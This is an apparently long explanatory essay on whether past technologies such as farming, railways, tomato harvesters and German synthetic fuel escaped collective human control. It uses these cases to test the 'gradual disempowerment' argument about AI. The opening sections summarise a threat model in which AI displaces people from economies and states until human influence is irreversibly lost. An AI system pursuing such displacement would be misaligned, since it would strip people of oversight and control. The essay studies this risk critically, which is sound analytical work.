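# Did earlier technologies ever escape collective human control?

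## What it would mean for a technology to escape collective control

Collective control of a technology is the ability of the people it affects to choose its course together and to correct it when it goes wrong. People have long disputed whether technology stays under such control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* dates the turn from admiration to suspicion to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that bans all machines for fear that they will keep improving until they replace humans. Less fantastic versions of the worry concern crops, engines, weapons and roads. People adopted these for good reasons, but on some accounts their descendants could neither do without them nor change what they had become.

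The dispute now bears on an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper whose first version came out in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any machine revolt, simply because AI replaces them there a step at a time. They start from a claim about the present and the past. Large societal systems such as markets and governments are "fairly aligned" with human preferences, and have stayed so because they could not run without people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, but the people who used them remained indispensable. In short form, the argument has six steps:

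1. Societal systems broadly reward and produce outcomes that people want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them that way: what people deliberately do, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and the thought, both of these weaken, and outcomes can drift away from what people want.
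4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, which change the economy in turn, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. The combined drift could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which the authors count as an existential catastrophe.

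A footnote limits "fairly aligned" to the claim that some alignment exists and that AI threatens it, not that these systems satisfy human preferences entirely or are just or ethical. That premise is hard to refute, since nearly every society satisfies some preferences of some people, and a 2026 forum essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, reasonably raises the question of how much alignment would be enough. The later steps of the argument depend on a stronger historical claim, that people were protected because they were indispensable. If some technologies escaped people's control while still depending on their work, then being needed was a weaker safeguard than the argument implies.

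### Explicit control and implicit alignment

The second step depends on the difference between explicit control and implicit alignment. Explicit control means deliberately steering a system, for instance by voting, regulation, strikes or consumer choice. Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve people because it cannot run without their work and cooperation.

Coffee drinkers who dislike how a company treats its growers can buy another brand, and a parliament can limit the pesticide in the beans. Both are forms of explicit control. But the company also needs people to pick, roast, ship and pour the coffee, so it has to pay them enough and keep them healthy enough to work, even if its owners care nothing for them and no law requires it. If machines did all this work, drinkers could still switch brands as long as they had money, but the company would no longer have any reason of its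 own to keep its former workers fed. Those workers would have lost their wages and could no longer put pressure on the company by refusing to work.

The last point suggests that the two are less separate than their names imply. A strike is a deliberate act, but it puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, whatever their voting rights. Implicit alignment may have given people only limited protection in the past, since plantation owners exploited their labourers even though they needed them.

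### Machines and the systems around them

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's broad sense, technology is the sum of the made things that people put to practical use, together with the ways of devising and making them. This includes both irrigated fields and gun foundries. Joseph Pitt's definition, "humanity at work", is so broad that it makes technical action hard to distinguish from action in general. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon included only machines whose operation helps maintain the conditions for their own continued running, which excludes knives and hammers. That is too narrow for a history that begins with farming, but the distinction is useful because a hammer can go unused for a year without anyone suffering, while a power grid probably could not.

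Most technologies that people fear losing control of are larger than any one machine. Vermaas, Kroes and colleagues, in *A Philosophy of Technology*, call an aeroplane a technical artefact and the world aviation system a sociotechnical system, because the system includes human operators and social rules such as legislation as well as the aircraft. The term comes from the study of working conditions in industry, and Ropohl (1999), in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*, proposed using it to describe and explain technology generally. In this wider sense, a sociotechnical system consists of machines and the organisations, laws, skills and habits that keep them working.

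People can control a machine without controlling the system it belongs to. A pilot has nearly complete command of an aeroplane but almost no influence on how much the world flies. Nobody else commands world aviation as the pilot commands the aeroplane. Airlines, airports, regulators and passengers each decide part of it.

People can build and run every part of such a system without controlling it, because causing something is different from controlling it. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) illustrates this difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't change its path once it has left the barrel, whereas someone flying a model aircraft by radio can keep correcting its course until it touches down.

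### Breakdown, domination and drift

People might say that technology is out of control when a boiler explodes, when a gunboat shells a village, or when the residents of a city want fewer cars but cannot get rid of them. They would mean something different in each case. The boiler malfunctioned, and a better valve or a more careful stoker would have prevented the accident. The gunboat worked perfectly and its captain was in full control of it, but the villagers had no control over it. Only in the city might the course of development have become one that nobody can change.

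Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, drew a related distinction among accidents, misuse and structural risks. Accidents arise when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse when somebody uses it unethically. Structural risks arise when a technology changes the situation in which people compete and decide, so that even careful and well-meaning people come under pressure to make dangerous choices. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring on a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. Scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as designed and without anyone misusing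 them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a test, which is to imagine one agent behaving differently and ask whether the danger falls. A more careful stoker would keep the boiler from exploding, but one more cautious railway planner in 1914 would have left every other country's timetables unchanged. They compare cases like the railway timetables to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

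Real events combine these kinds of trouble. Investigations found that the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision system, but the apparent malfunction was partly a product of career and market pressure.

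Even when the causes are structural, people may still be able to change a technology's course. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can alter everyone's incentives at once, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual obstacle is that regulators lack resources and competence. No overarching authority can do this between countries, although governments have sometimes done it by treaty.

### Four questions to ask of every case

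"Did people control it?" is too coarse a question to put to cases as far apart as the first farms and the atomic bomb. It breaks into four:

- Choice: did people decide on the outcome, or did it add up from decisions about other things?
- Benefit: did it serve the people who lived with it?
- Correction: could they change it once they saw what it did?
- Breadth: who had a say?

The answers can differ. In a hypothetical valley of forty farms, one household buys an electric pump, the neighbours copy it, and within ten years nobody draws water by hand. The farmers never made this decision together. The pumping also dries out a marsh where mosquitoes bred, and the valley's fevers stop. Everybody is better off, though nobody chose that outcome. The old hand wells are still there, so the farmers could go back to using them.

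Some years later the landowners vote, forty to nothing, to replace their barley with orchards, and they borrow for thirty years to build a packing house. This time the choice is deliberate. They prosper for fifteen years, until the water table drops. All forty now want to return to barley, but the trees are security for the loan, the grain mill has closed, and the miller's children have moved away. The landowners can't undo a decision they made unanimously, and the labourers who pick the fruit and the town downstream never had a vote.

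In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher of technology Jedlička (2026) borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People choose once when they invent the technology and again when they adopt it. The image fits the household that bought the first pump. It fits the drained marsh less well, because forty households made separate decisions and none of them was considering the marsh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the consequences of technological decisions typically emerge only in the aggregate, far from the people who decided, and hardly anyone can foresee them or trace them to particular decisions. Human choices alone can therefore produce an outcome that nobody chose.

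Most of the literature on correcting technologies responds to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In the account Croy (1996) gives in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know of the harm and are able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that these two conditions are seldom met at the same time. In 1908 anyone could easily have changed the design and use of the motor car, but nobody could have predicted its effect on city air. By the time the effects were plain, so much else depended on the car that change had become slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake does little damage and people can discover it quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense.

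Croy accepts the value of keeping decisions easy to correct but doubts that this principle can guide anyone. Keeping them correctable costs money, and if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out how much it was worth spending to watch for it. Knowledge also grows gradually. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the effects of electric cars than forecasters in 1908 could say about cars. I think Croy is right about this second point, which matters for reading history because there are usually years between complete ignorance and complete entrenchment when people know something and can still act.

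Collingridge's deeper concern was how widely control is shared. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that by social control he meant the scope for people whom decision-makers usually exclude to shape where a technology goes. They add that the word "control" is as problematic as it is helpful. One reason for caution is that a society as a whole can have a high degree of control while most of its members have none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and acknowledges that this number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people.

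### Who "humanity" is, and what would count as evidence

Human control of technology is shared among companies, regulators and several levels of government, which all make decisions about it and try to deal with the consequences. One result is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands", in which it is hard to hold anyone responsible because many people each have part of the knowledge and power.

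Voting does not always give a group a single, consistent set of preferences. Suppose three towns must agree on one link between them. Ashby ranks a railway first, a road second and a canal third. Barton prefers the road, then the canal, then the railway. Corley prefers the canal, then the railway, then the road. Two of the three towns prefer the railway to the road, two prefer the road to the canal, and two prefer the canal to the railway. Whichever link they build, a majority would have preferred another. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining such rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions in every case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that in most situations with many voters, nobody can rigorously define what the voters jointly want.

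The claim that humanity wanted one thing and got another because of technology is therefore rarely possible to check. Collective control has to mean that the people affected have some way to decide what to do and can reconsider the decision later, which is a more modest standard than carrying out a common will.

Evidence that people lost collective control of a technology has to rule out more ordinary explanations. People sometimes choose a harmful outcome knowingly, or leave an unintended one in place when they could reverse it but don't care to. A technology may also persist because a powerful owner blocks every alternative, in which case somebody still controls it. The case for real loss of control is strongest where the people affected knew of the harm, many of them tried to change course by the means available to them, they failed, and no single party could have given them what they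 wanted by backing down. A successful reversal counts against it, as does a comparable society that had access to the same technology and handled it differently.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone. Legal powers therefore reveal little about control unless we know what happened when people tried to use them. The paper reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence and have also lost, for good, any realistic means of restoring it. Historians can sometimes establish that influence was lost, but it is much harder to establish that the loss was permanent, since even a failure that has lasted fifty years may still end.

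The hardest evidence to interpret is the absence of any attempt to change a technology. People may have been content with it, thought change impossible, or had nowhere to raise the matter. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* uses this problem to question the premise that societal systems are fairly aligned, asking whether public compliance with a system shows that it is good enough. Because the earliest farmers left no writing, most of what archaeologists can observe about them is compliance.

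## Theories that technology governs itself, and the historians who disagreed

People may go along with a technology for generations because they are content with it or because they can no longer picture life without it. Several twentieth-century writers thought the second was true of industrial society. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill, society with the industrial capitalist.

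Scholars now call this kind of thinking technological determinism, a family of views that stress technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. Autonomy here means that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people want. Someone can doubt technology's autonomy but still accept that it shapes society, for instance by holding that army budgets decide which engines get built and that those engines then change everyone's lives. Hard determinists think people's wishes have almost no influence on the outcome. Soft determinists think technology pushes societies strongly in certain directions, but that laws, markets and beliefs also influence them.

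### Ellul's technique and Mumford's bribe

Jacques Ellul, a French legal scholar and sociologist, set out one of the most uncompromising versions of the theory that technology governs itself in *The Technological Society* (1954). He defined his subject, "technique", as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency". This includes administration, medicine and propaganda as well as machines.

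Ellul argued that technique spreads because people compare methods. Someone with a task to do works out which available method is the most efficient, and that leaves nothing to choose. The new method has unforeseen side effects, which people deal with by adopting further methods that have side effects of their own. Methods from separate fields also combine. Ellul thought this growth was irreversible and that moral objections could not slow it. "Technique tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitations," he wrote (quoted in a 2018 essay about him in The Tyee, a Canadian online magazine). On his view, the cruelty of a battery farm does not count as an objection to it, but evidence that it produces eggs less cheaply than another method would.

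But efficiency is always measured against some goal. A canal may move coal with the least energy and a railway in the least time, and nobody can calculate which is better until somebody has decided how much speed matters. The American political theorist Langdon Winner summarises Ellul's answer in a passage that Mars Hill Audio reproduces: as means become very effective, people come to treat their ends as settled and stop discussing them, so they default to whatever is most efficient. This is a claim about behaviour that could be true of a railway company but false of a parliament debating speed limits. Ellul's larger thesis is harder to test, because if "technique" means whatever methods are most efficient, it is close to true by definition that technique wins on efficiency.

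He was also less fatalistic than his writing suggests. According to The Tyee, he denied being a pessimist and wanted people to choose deliberately which technologies to bring into their communities. It is hard to see how they could do so if technique cannot be limited.

The American historian and critic Lewis Mumford argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. The democratic kind is small in scale, and the craftsman or farmer directs it. The authoritarian kind began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of labourers, soldiers and officials into what Mumford regarded as machines with human parts. These machines were powerful but fragile, because the people in them had purposes of their own and sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought automation had finally removed that weakness.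 His argument comes close to the idea of implicit alignment, which appeared sixty years later, except that the ancient rulers he had in mind needed their labourers and still drove them by force.

Mumford argued that modern citizens, even though they can vote, accept such a system because it offers them a "magnificent bribe". Everyone can have food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even a privileged few could hardly get before. In return, they must ask for nothing that the system doesn't provide and take everything it does, in the amounts that suit the system, and he wrote that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains."

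Mumford did not deny that the goods were real. In terms of the four questions, people get the benefit and give up correction and breadth. This explains why so few rebel, without assuming that they are fools. But people who simply liked the goods, and would accept the same bargain again, would behave the same way. To tell a bribe from a good bargain, one would need to find people who tried to refuse part of the package and see how they fared. Mumford offers little evidence of this kind. He does point to changes under way or within reach, such as childbirth with less hospital routine and cities redesigned for walkers. He called the essay a warning, not a prediction.

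### How control slips away without anyone taking it

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) asks what people could sensibly mean when they say that technology is out of control, given that machines have no will, and describes several processes that would fit that description. Winner, who was a student at Berkeley in the 1960s, recalls that a speech on the university's steps in December 1964 first made the problem clear to him. The speaker told students to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop.

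One is technological drift, in which people develop each technology for a narrow purpose and the results interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Nobody controls the combined effect, even though each user still controls their own tool. Winner did not think this excused the planners. He observed that not intending a consequence is not quite the same as intending to avoid it, since the original plan seldom contains anything to prevent it. The forty farmers who bought pumps and dried out a marsh are an example of drift, though they were lucky in the result.

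A simpler failure is that people accept technology without thinking about it. Winner writes that techniques had become so much a part of everyday life that people hardly saw them, and that people took each disruption as inevitable "simply because no one bothered to ask" about other possibilities. Where this is the whole explanation, people have only stopped exercising control, and they could recover a good deal of it by asking about those possibilities.

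Reverse adaptation is a deeper change, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have instead of looking for means to their ends. A school might adopt machine-marked tests because they are quick, and find ten years later that it teaches mainly what the machine can mark, though nobody there ever decided that this was most worth knowing. Winner thought that efficiency, speed and precise measurement had become ends in themselves in this way, in parts of life where people would once have thought them out of place.

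He found the same pattern in large organisations. A company or agency that runs a big technical system may control the markets it sells to, influence the politicians meant to regulate it, look for a mission that suits its equipment, stimulate the needs it serves, and discover a crisis that justifies expansion. A space agency that has finished landing people on the moon, for example, still has its rockets and engineers and good reason to find them another destination. Managers protecting their jobs and budgets would be enough to explain all this, even if technology has no logic of its own.

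In reverse adaptation, people's standards move to match what a technology can deliver, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that it serves them well. But standards change for many reasons, and a historian who claims reverse adaptation should show that they changed after the technology arrived and because of it. Without that evidence, the idea can be used to dismiss anyone who says they are happy with a technology.

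Winner owes much to Ellul, including the observation that means crowd out ends, but he rejects what he calls "naive technological determinism", the idea that technology develops purely from an internal dynamic and then directly moulds society. He also prefers to write about particular "technologies", where Ellul wrote about one all-embracing technique. Most importantly, Winner thinks people have real choices, far more than Ellul allowed, though like Collingridge he thinks they have most of them while a technology is new. He compares innovations to laws, which legislators could have drafted differently but which are hard to repeal. In the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner proposes that people deliberately disconnect or dismantle some systems to learn what they depend on.

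### Bridges, tomatoes and bombs

If technologies resemble laws, some of them should favor one group over another. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) opens with what became the field's most famous example, the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built some two hundred of them. A few cleared the kerb by only nine feet, too low for a twelve-foot bus. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that he built them low on purpose, to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, away from places such as Jones Beach, a public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. On Winner's account, the overpasses would continue to keep these people out long after Moses died.

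Bernward Joerges, a sociologist in Berlin, checked the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He reports that American parkways excluded buses and lorries anyway, and he found only one exception, a road to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon. Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted them, and higher bridges would have cost a great deal. People could also reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges could trace the claim about Moses's intention only to two people whom Caro interviewed, one of whom was recalling events from almost half a century before. Moses wrote in 1951 that the 80-cent fare was driving poorer families to Coney Island instead.

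In *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, a reply to critics, Joerges (1999) maintained that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account. Nor did he defend Moses, whom he called an "undemocratic scoundrel". He argued more broadly that a structure has power over people only through the rules and rights attached to it. On Long Island, it was the rule against buses that excluded people.

That seems right about the parkways as they were, but it underrates how hard the bridges are to change. A park authority can repeal a bus ban in an afternoon, but a twelve-foot bus still won't fit under a nine-foot arch. The bridges could therefore have made exclusion harder to undo whatever Moses intended, and this was the part of Winner's argument that mattered most for control. Winner did lose his evidence that Moses intended to exclude people. Even if Moses had intended it, this would have been a case of one official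 controlling a technology effectively, at other people's expense.

The tomato harvester, also in Winner's essay, is more useful here because nobody seems to have planned the outcome. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and, in later models, sorts it electronically. Breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive the handling. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors did not want to concentrate the industry. Winner argued that agricultural research had favored large growers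 for decades, so they already had the advantage before anyone designed the machine.

The farm workers had no part in the decision, though a legal-aid organisation later sued the university on their behalf. Disabled Americans had more success. Designers of buses, pavements and buildings had shut them out, mostly through neglect. In the 1970s disabled people organised, and many of the things that had excluded them were soon being rebuilt. Even solid, long-standing arrangements can change once the people they harm can make themselves heard.

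One of Winner's cases is also evidence against Ellul. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in his Chicago reaper works, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled men had. McCormick wanted to break the moulders' union, and he abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was gone. An employer with enough money could evidently ignore the one best way for as long as he chose.

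All these technologies could have taken another form, but in the essay's second half Winner considers whether some technologies could not. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need strict authority even after a workers' revolution, because someone has to coordinate the work. Winner separates claims that a technology *requires* a certain political arrangement from claims that it is merely *compatible* with one. Advocates of solar power, for example, say it is compatible with local democracy. He also asks whether the arrangement stays within the technical system or spreads to the rest of society. He accepts that the atomic bomb requires a rigid chain of command, whoever owns it. He is unsure about railways and factories, because the fact that large hierarchical firms ran them doesn't prove that nothing else could have. He worried more about how easily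 people can shut down any argument about fairness by saying "that's no way to run a railroad."

### The bicycle, and how the machine disappears

In the 1980s a group of sociologists and historians went further and asked whether technologies have fixed effects at all. They called their approach the social construction of technology, and argued that social groups decide what a technology becomes by how they design, interpret and use it. The standard example of this approach comes from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984).

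Pinch and Bijker traced the bicycle's development in the order it happened, asking which groups cared about the machine and what problem each group saw in it. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled penny-farthing because it was fast and a little dangerous. Women in long skirts and older men saw a machine that they could not ride, or that would throw them over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker called this "interpretive flexibility", meaning that the same object could be a success to one group and a failure to another. Designers tried tricycles, smaller front wheels and saddles set further back, and for years nobody could have said which would win, although in hindsight the history looks like steady progress from the penny-farthing to today's low, chain-driven bicycle.

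The air tyre shows how such a dispute ends. Its promoters offered it as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people thought the fat tyres ridiculous. Once riders on air tyres began to win races, racers saw the tyre as a way to go faster, and the opposition faded. Pinch and Bijker called this process "closure", in which the groups stop disagreeing and one design comes to seem obvious. By their dating, the low "safety" bicycle took from 1879 to 1898 to reach its lasting form.

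This is strong evidence against the idea that there was a single efficient design for engineers to find. It is less informative about what happens after closure, when factories, repair shops and habits have developed around the winning design, a process the historian Thomas Hughes called momentum. The bicycle is also an easy case because it was a fairly small consumer product. People who disliked it could decline to buy one, and manufacturers had good reason to care what they wanted.

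Winner replied in 1993 with *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He objected that constructivists study the groups that take part in shaping a technology, so people who have no voice or have been kept out may never appear in their histories, although they live with the result. He added that constructivists showed little interest in consequences once a design had settled. A constructivist history of the tomato harvester could cover every dispute over the sorting mechanism among the engineers, plant breeders, canners and big growers without mentioning the tomato pickers.

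The objection is fair, though the method can partly answer it. Pinch and Bijker did include women who could not ride the high-wheeled bicycle and people who hated cyclists. But women were future customers, whereas the harvester's designers needed nothing from the pickers, so a historian has to look for the pickers deliberately.

Historians mostly rejected determinism. Smith writes that those who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally agree that they are social products, open to democratic control. In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe examined how scholars of technology use the term. He reviewed 60 references, taking the top 20 results of a Google Scholar search for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals on technology and society. He described it as predominantly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain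 kinds of claim.

A sample of this kind probably overstates the disagreement. If the word is used mainly as an accusation, a search for it will find the accusers but may miss an economic historian who credits the steam engine with remaking Britain and never uses the word. Sixty references from one field's journals can show which views were respectable in that field, but not who was right.

Thomas Misa, a historian of technology, had noticed in 1988 that historians' conclusions about whether machines cause social change tend to depend on the scale of their studies. Historians who study whole societies over long periods treat machines as causes, while those who closely study particular firms, inventors or workshops do not, and Misa thought this second approach left no room for machines to be causes. A historian who interviewed the forty farmers would find forty sensible decisions about pumps,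 each of which could have gone the other way. Another who had only the valley's well records and fever statistics would write that the pump transformed the region, and both accounts could be accurate.

So the close studies do not refute determinism as thoroughly as their number suggests. They show that people made choices at every step, which a soft determinist can accept. A pressure that affects everyone, such as competition between firms or states (the mechanism Dafoe proposed), may be nearly impossible to see in a study of one workshop, because everybody there takes it for granted. By contrast, histories written on a large enough scale leave out the rejected designs and the people who lost the argument, which makes the outcome look inevitable.

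### Why public talk about AI stays determinist

Critics of determinism have had little effect outside universities. The historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses this in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, May 2026). His main example is an October 2025 video in which the American senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI and robotics could destroy perhaps 100 million jobs in ten years. Zachary thinks the video treats AI as a force from outside society to which people can only adapt. He sees the same assumption in Joe Biden's farewell address as president in January 2025, which called for safeguards, and in AI companies' talk of "guardrails", since a guardrail is built beside a road whose direction is already settled.

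Sanders is a slightly odd choice of determinist, because he says the outcome is not inevitable and proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, higher taxes on the rich and public health insurance. He treats the arrival of AI as given but believes politics can change its consequences, which is soft determinism at most.

Zachary wonders whether people who talk this way suffer from "false consciousness", the Marxist term for not knowing what drives one's own thinking. A plainer explanation may be that very few people help design AI, so for nearly everyone else it does arrive from outside. Dotson (2015) similarly argues that the constraints people live under shape their experience, and so their belief that certain technologies are unavoidable. If that is right, people who hold this belief are partly perceiving, accurately, how little say they have over technology.

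Zachary also partly blames scholars. He quotes an essay from about 2001 in which Winner called the field "inward looking" and said that its new ideas worked well for reconstructing past choices but seemed "distinctly impotent" for matters at hand. Zachary wants scholars to take determinist analysis seriously again to study the limits that technological systems impose.

He also gives a reason to be careful with it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might soon be possible and hinted that Germany was interested. The warning helped start the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb in order to have it before Germany did. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

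## Three ways a technology becomes hard to steer: momentum, lock-in and competition

The American historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the resistance to change that a technical system builds up over time. He studied the origins of Germany's enormous effort to make petrol from coal in *Technological Momentum in History* (1969), and later used the idea to settle part of the quarrel between determinists and constructivists. He thought each side was describing a different stage in a technology's life. People shape a technical system fairly freely while it is young. As it grows, money, skills and organisations gather around it, and it increasingly shapes the society that built it.

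Momentum, lock-in and competition could each take a technology out of people's control, and none of them requires machines to have a will of their own. In lock-in, people keep using a technology because others already use it. In competition, groups adopt whatever makes them powerful because they expect their rivals to do the same.

### Momentum and German petrol

Hydrogenation means making a substance react with hydrogen. Around 1900, chemists worried that farmers would run short of nitrogen fertiliser, much of which came from deposits in Chile. Fritz Haber found that nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process. BASF opened its first ammonia plant at Oppau in 1913. At this stage the technology met a need that people had already recognised.

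During the First World War, BASF gained a new customer, the German army. The British blockade had cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrate the army needed for explosives, so the government helped BASF build a much larger plant at Leuna. After 1918 the army stopped buying, but BASF still had its compressors, its steel reaction vessels and a large staff who could run reactions at pressures few other companies could handle. The staff looked for other things to hydrogenate. In 1923 they began making methanol. In 1925 BASF bought the rights to Friedrich Bergius's process for turning coal into oil and merged with other German chemical companies to form IG Farben.

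Germany had good reasons to want petrol from coal. Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, explains that liquid fuels burned more cleanly than coal, held more energy and were easier to handle. German scientists and engineers wanted a domestic source so that the country would never be without them. But soon after IG Farben began producing petrol at Leuna in 1927, new oil fields and then the Depression lowered the world price until synthetic petrol cost several times as much as imported petrol. The company considered giving up, but carried on. In December 1933 it signed an agreement with the new Nazi government, which wanted fuel that a blockade could not cut off. IG Farben agreed to expand production at Leuna, and the state guaranteed it a price for ten years that covered its costs and a return on its capital.

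Hughes argued that many able people at IG Farben had committed their careers, and their company's money, to one kind of chemistry, which made a government that needed that chemistry a very attractive partner. He did not argue that the machinery had forced the company into this agreement. Sympathy for the Nazis doesn't explain the agreement well, at least in Bosch's case. Hayes writes in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch* that Bosch opposed the Nazis but also laid the basis for their recruitment of the German chemical industry. Hayes calls Hughes's study excellent and path-breaking, but considers it superseded by his own later book.

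A simpler explanation is that managers with a failing investment went looking for a subsidy. In Britain, Imperial Chemical Industries had built a large ammonia works at Billingham, and in the Depression it had more capacity than it could use. It too turned to making petrol from coal, and in 1934 Parliament guaranteed British-made petrol a tax advantage. Two companies with similar equipment and experience had asked very different governments for the same kind of help. This fits Hughes's account and the simpler explanation equally well, since both companies had money at stake as well as expertise.

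The German government could have refused, and the programme might have ended in 1933. Instead, Germany built twelve coal-hydrogenation plants by the end of the Second World War. The Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits such plants with keeping the country fighting. Hayes points to evidence that IG Farben had not recovered its costs by 1945.

Hughes found momentum on a larger scale in electric power. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, an essay about his book *Networks of Power* (1983), traces it to engineers who learn particular ways of approaching problems, manufacturers who build factories for specialised parts, and banks whose fortunes come to depend on the equipment. Another essay on his theory, *Momentum*, adds that large systems tend to absorb whatever might disturb them. For example, a big company buys its suppliers and tries to control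 its workers' unions.

Hughes nevertheless believed that technology was "quite tamable", according to *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview with him in American Heritage. His evidence included the small-town councils of Victorian England, which held up electrification for years. He explained that the British valued local government, and that a large regional network did not suit many small authorities. London ended up with many small power stations, while Chicago and Berlin had a few large ones. The lack of a large, well-organised supply held back London's industry.

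The councils show that people can resist a technology, but the one they resisted had barely been introduced. Under Hughes's own theory, we would expect resistance to succeed at that stage. Stronger evidence that people can control technology would be a large, established system that they managed to redirect.

If a technology has momentum, historians should be able to find people who stood to lose from a change and worked to prevent it, such as owners, engineers, officials and employees. Historians should also find that opponents did better against young systems than against old ones, and that old systems became easier to change when their equipment wore out or a crisis ruined their owners.

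### Lock-in, with numbers

A technology can also persist when nobody is defending it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Once somewhat more drivers happen to keep left, everyone else has a strong reason to do the same. The winning side need not be the better one, and nobody could have predicted which side would win. Offering individual drivers a small reward for changing sides would then be useless or even harmful.

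Economists say that a technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. This may happen because engineers improve it with experience or because users need to use compatible equipment. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railway gauge, since a gauge is more valuable to a railway if connecting lines use it too.

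Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B, and equal numbers of two types of buyer, R and S. They arrive one at a time in random order. Each buys whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keeps it. Suppose R-types get 10 from A and 8 from B, S-types get the reverse, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value:

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
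| R-type | 10 + 0.1 × number who have A | 8 + 0.1 × number who have B |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1 × number who have A | 10 + 0.1 × number who have B |

At first every buyer chooses the technology they naturally prefer, so each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. An R-type will choose B only when B's lead is worth more than the 2 points by which R-types prefer A. Each adopter adds 0.1 points, so B must lead by more than 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 adopters.

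If 20 people have A and 41 have B, the next R-type values A at 10 + 2 = 12 and B at 8 + 4.1 = 12.1, and so buys B. S-types would buy B anyway, so from then on everyone buys B and its lead keeps growing. If A gets more than 20 ahead, everyone buys A instead.

Chance will eventually push one technology's lead past 20, which takes 441 buyers on average with these numbers. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take over the market, but not which one, because a few extra S-types among the early buyers might decide the outcome.

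The same arithmetic gives the cost of changing course. When A and B are level, a subsidy of just over 2 is enough to get an R-type to buy B. The subsidy must be just over 12 when A leads by 100, and just over 102 when A leads by 1,000. Arthur concluded that small subsidies would not revive a technology that had dropped out of the market, but large ones could switch the whole market and drive out the winner.

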